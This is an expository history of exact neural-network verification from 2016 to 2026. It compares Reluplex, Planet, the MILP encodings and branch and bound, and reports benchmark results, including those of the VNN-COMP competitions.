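Bunel and colleagues compared Planet and Reluplex in 2017. Both were extremely fast on the collision queries, where the network has few layers. On 188 queries about the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex solved 79 per cent with a limit of two hours per query, more than Planet or any other existing method they tested. Planet probably solved fewer because it had to examine too many branches. It was faster on each branch, averaging 1.5 milliseconds in a closer analysis of 20 of these queries, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex.

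One reason is that Planet builds its triangles once and keeps them throughout the search. Suppose that x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and that one ReLU has the input x and another has the input x − 0.1. The second ReLU's original triangle allows an output of up to 0.24 when its input is 0. If MiniSat then makes the first ReLU active, x cannot be negative, and a new triangle for the second ReLU would allow only 0.08. Planet adds the constraint x ≥ 0 but keeps the old triangle.

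Bunel and colleagues built a verifier that splits on ReLUs and uses the same triangles as Planet, but recalculates all bounds after every split. It took 1.69 seconds per branch, more than a thousand times as long as Planet, but still performed significantly better on the ACAS Xu queries. Recalculation helps most in deep networks, where loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next layer even looser.

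Planet also lacks a good way of choosing which node to split, because it relies on MiniSat's general-purpose heuristic, which ignores the network's structure. Ehlers names the lack of a specialised heuristic as a limitation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* states that Planet has no heuristic at all for this choice, which is imprecise given its use of MiniSat's.

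## How separate groups arrived at the same problem in 2017

Between October 2016 and November 2017, at least nine research groups published methods for verifying neural networks. The researchers who built the three best-known tools read at least some of one another's papers, but their algorithms have little in common.

### Who published what

- October 2016: Huang and colleagues at Oxford published DLV.
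- February 2017: Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex. Both groups presented their tools that summer at CAV, the verification conference where Pulina and Tacchella had presented NeVer seven years earlier.
- May 2017: Ehlers published Planet and presented it in October at ATVA, another verification conference. At the same meeting, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, presented their MILP method.
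- June 2017: Lomuscio and Maganti of Imperial College London published another MILP method for ReLU networks.
- August 2017: Xiang, Tran and Johnson published a method for computing a set that contains every output a network can produce. The set can also contain other values, so the method is not exact.
- September 2017: Narodytska and colleagues published a method for binarised networks. The fortiss researchers followed with their own in October.
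- November 2017: Bunel and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of the new tools, and Tjeng and Tedrake published their MILP method.

In a binarised network, weights and activations are restricted to 1 and −1, which makes the network small and quick to run. It also means that a solver can do without arithmetic on real numbers. Suppose a node has the inputs a, b and c and the weights 1, −1 and 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive. The sum has three terms, each 1 or −1, so it is positive exactly when at least two of them are 1. With "true" for 1 and "false" for −1, the node computes

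(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)

An ordinary SAT solver can handle this formula without any rounding, but the method works only for networks of this special type.

### How independent the groups were

The papers' citations show that the groups were not completely isolated from one another. Katz and colleagues criticise DLV, Huang and colleagues respond to the criticism, and Ehlers discusses both DLV and Reluplex. Ehlers and the Katz group also cite Pulina and Tacchella, so they knew about the earlier work on sigmoid networks.

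Reluplex appeared four months after DLV, and Planet three months after Reluplex, which left little time for one group to build on another's tool. These dates do not show when each project began, so the differences between the algorithms are better evidence that the groups worked separately. DLV tests grid points, Reluplex repairs violated ReLUs inside the simplex method, and Planet uses a SAT solver to choose ReLU phases. Reluplex and Planet both use GLPK, but this is weak evidence of a connection because anyone could download it. Ehlers, who developed Planet, probably learned from the Reluplex paper, but Planet is not a version of Reluplex.

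The MILP groups, by contrast, arrived at almost the same method. Bunel and colleagues point out that Cheng and colleagues and Lomuscio and Maganti both encode a ReLU with a symmetric range from −M to M. Katz and colleagues had already written a similar encoding to test Gurobi. Switching constraints on and off with a large constant is a standard technique in MILP, so the similarity does not imply that anyone copied it.

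Contact between the groups increased after publication. Bunel and colleagues wrote software to convert queries between Reluplex's and Planet's input formats, and reported errors to the developers of both. They could not test the existing MILP tools because those tools' developers had not released the code, so they wrote their own version.

### What the groups had in common

All these groups could use solvers that other people had spent years improving. Reluplex's way of handing over case splits also comes from earlier work, a 2006 paper on "splitting on demand" co-written by Barrett, one of Reluplex's developers. But good solvers cannot explain why so many groups started when they did, since Z3, MiniSat and Gurobi all predate NeVer.

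Industry was interested too. Two of Reluplex's five developers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had worked on the ACAS Xu networks, which gave the team a real system to verify and properties that aircraft engineers cared about. Intel Labs sponsored and collaborated with the Stanford group, and an Intel researcher reran some of the robustness queries and got similar results. Aviation's interest was not new, as Zakrzewski had been trying to get networks certified for aircraft since 1999.

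The newer conditions were adversarial examples and the spread of ReLU networks. DLV would hardly have taken the form it did without adversarial examples, but ReLUs probably mattered more for exact verification. Bunel and colleagues write that most networks in practical use are piecewise linear. If sigmoids had remained standard, the same researchers using the same solvers would still have had to approximate them.

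### Branch and bound as a common description

In the first version of their paper, from November 2017, Bunel and colleagues treated Reluplex, Planet and MILP as separate strategies and compared them with their own new method, based on branch and bound. In a revised version, they described Reluplex and Planet as forms of branch and bound too. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the longer paper that followed in 2020, the earlier work appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018.

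Branch and bound is a general method for finding the lowest value of a function over a region. To use it for verification, Bunel and colleagues first add layers to the network so that the property holds exactly when a single output stays positive. If the property is "y stays below 0.5", the new output is 0.5 − y. Extra max-pooling nodes can join conditions with "and" or "or". A property such as "clear of conflict is the best advisory" then needs only one query, whereas Katz and colleagues ran four.

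The method repeats three operations:

1. **Bounding.** Use a relaxation to compute a value that the output cannot fall below in the current region. Also run the network on some inputs from the region. If any output is negative, the property is false and the search ends.
2. **Pruning.** Discard the region if its lower bound is positive, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. **Branching.** Otherwise, split the region into parts and start again with each part.

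A network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 with a separate node for each ReLU and x between −1 and 2. The output is always 0.5, but a relaxation does not force the two nodes to be equal. At x = 0, Planet's triangles allow the first node to output 0 and the second 0.67. The lower bound is therefore −0.17, and the method has to branch.

Halving the range gives one part from 0.5 to 2 and another from −1 to 0.5. In the first part, both ReLUs are active and the lower bound is 0.5. In the second part, new triangles limit the second node's output to 0.33 when x is 0, so the lower bound is 0.17. Both bounds are positive, so the method prunes both parts, which proves the property.

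The tools differ in how they carry out these operations:

| | Reluplex | Planet | Bunel and colleagues' first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | splits a ReLU after too many repairs | picks a phase for a node | halves the input region along its longest side |
| Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | looser than a triangle | triangle, built once | triangle, rebuilt for every part |
| Search for a counterexample | repairs violated ReLUs | finds one only when every node has a phase | tries random inputs |
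| Which part comes next | no particular priority | no particular priority | the part with the lowest bound |

Reluplex and Planet prune a branch if its relaxation has no solution that violates the property. They do not compute the lower bound as a number, but for a yes-or-no query this check serves the same purpose.

The shared description made it easy to see which parts of each tool could be replaced, but it leaves out Planet's conflict clauses. Planet uses these clauses to carry information from one branch of the search to another, which plain branch and bound does not do.

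DLV does not fit the description, because it does not bound the network's behaviour between its grid points. Bunel and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it lacks formal guarantees. They also left out NeVer, which is not exact, and the methods for binarised networks.

### The first comparison on shared benchmarks

Bunel and colleagues gave each solver two hours and 20 gigabytes of memory per query on a single processor core. They took the ACAS Xu queries from Katz and colleagues and the vehicle-collision queries from Ehlers, and built a third set themselves. The table gives the share of queries that each method answered correctly:

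| Benchmark | Queries | Reluplex | Planet | MILP (Gurobi) | Branch and bound on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 79.8% | 46.3% | 49.5% | 83.5% |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twin networks | 81 | 53.1% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 28.4% |

On ACAS Xu, the new method solved only slightly more queries than Reluplex but was much faster. It was the fastest on 147 of the 162 queries that at least one method solved. For violated properties, it took about two minutes on average and Reluplex took 35, while Planet found no counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues suggest that random sampling works well here because the networks have only five inputs, so a modest number of samples covers the region.

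The order reversed on the 500 collision queries. Planet was the fastest on 354 of them, and its proofs took 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 29 seconds for the new method. All the methods finished well within the time limit, so these queries provide little evidence about harder problems.

The twin networks are larger versions of the example above. Each contains two identical copies of a network with random weights. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so the output always equals the constant and the property, that the output is positive, is true by construction. Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the number and width of the layers, and the constant.

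Their own method did worst on these networks, and the small example shows why. One halving was enough with a constant of 0.5, but with 0.01 the method has to halve the part around x = 0 seven times before the error of the triangles falls below the constant. A solver that splits on phases needs at most one split for each ReLU, whatever the constant is. More inputs make the problem worse, because halving the range of each of 25 inputs once produces about 34 million parts. In the experiments, both a smaller constant and more inputs slowed the new method much more than they slowed Planet or Gurobi.

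The twin networks are artificial, and Bunel and colleagues note that their exact duplication may favour solvers that choose phases explicitly. Still, the results show a real weakness. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and in the 2020 paper the researchers added a strategy for branching on ReLUs in convolutional networks.

The comparison also revealed errors in Reluplex, which reported three violated collision properties as proved. Its developers traced this to numerical instability. On 17 of the twin networks, Reluplex returned counterexamples to a property that holds.

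Gurobi had a similar problem when Bunel and colleagues used it to find any solution with an output of zero or less. It could stop at a solution with an output of exactly zero, and because of the large constants in the encoding, that solution was sometimes not a real counterexample. Having Gurobi minimise the output instead removed these errors on the collision queries.

### When verification became a recognised area

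A research area can be considered recognised when people outside the founding groups work on the same problem, test their methods on the same examples and meet regularly to discuss them. By the end of 2017, neural network verification met only some of these criteria.

In 2017, at least two papers on neural network verification appeared at CAV and two at ATVA. Shared benchmarks were only starting to appear. Bunel and colleagues complained that the lack of a common set made it hard to measure progress, and assembled one from other groups' queries. Two surveys followed in 2018, one by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues and one by Huang, Kroening and colleagues. Both teams included researchers who had built verifiers.

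Regular meetings probably also date from 2018. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, counts the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification as the ninth, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call it the third. The higher number seems to include an earlier series of workshops on formal methods for systems that use machine learning. That series held its sixth meeting in 2023, so if it was annual, it began in 2018.

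The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) started in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks for 2025. In 2026 the competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. The three tools of 2016 and 2017 started the research area, but it didn't have all the usual signs of an established one until about 2020.

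### Where the 2017 ideas stand in 2026

Branch and bound has become the standard design. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 combine it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. Like Planet, these tools enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines, but they usually don't solve a linear program. They use one line above the ReLU and one below, and substitute these lines backwards through the layers to bound the output in terms of the inputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds. A graphics processor can compute these bounds for many branches at once.

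Results on the ACAS Xu queries, still in use after nine years, give some idea of the progress. The competition version has 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violations. These include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. In 2017, the best method in Bunel and colleagues' comparison solved 157 of 188 queries with a limit of two hours each.

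Part of this gain comes from hardware, because each of the three tools had a graphics processor and 32 virtual processors. But nnenum still solved 183 with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

Good bounds alone are not enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses an attack to search for a counterexample, then computes bounds without branching. It solved 92 of the 186 queries, including 54 of the 139 proofs. The other 85 proofs needed branching or better bounds.

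MILP is still used, but in a smaller role. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds with its own method and then uses Tjeng and colleagues' MILP formulation. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also includes a MILP solver. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which suggests that combining the known methods no longer takes years of specialist work.

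NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still uses the SMT approach. It learns conflict clauses from failed branches, as Planet did, but uses newer methods to compute bounds. It solved 2,637 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner. The organisers also recorded 94 NeuralSAT results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so speed alone does not explain its lower score.

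Reluplex's most distinctive idea, repairing violated ReLUs during simplex, has no obvious successor among the 2026 entries. Verifiers now find counterexamples largely with gradient-based attacks and prove that none exist mainly by bound propagation. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not take part in 2026, although its developers had contributed one of the benchmarks. Entry is voluntary, so Marabou's absence does not mean that nobody uses it.

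One benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, using gadgets inspired by the Reluplex NP-completeness proof. Half are satisfiable and half are not, and the organisers know the right answer to every query, so they can detect faulty verifiers. A second output rejects inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which the gadget printed in 2017 failed to do.

Binarised networks have become a niche. One benchmark includes three that classify traffic signs, the largest with about 1.8 million binary weights. But none of the 13 tools is designed specifically for such networks, and the leading ones handle binarised layers as just another layer type.

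No exact verifier has adopted DLV's method of declaring a region safe after testing a finite set of points. The most similar tool in the competition is SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if those outputs stay within the limits. Its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so SobolBox scored −110 on a set of 21 queries about image generators, with 19 correct answers and two wrong ones.
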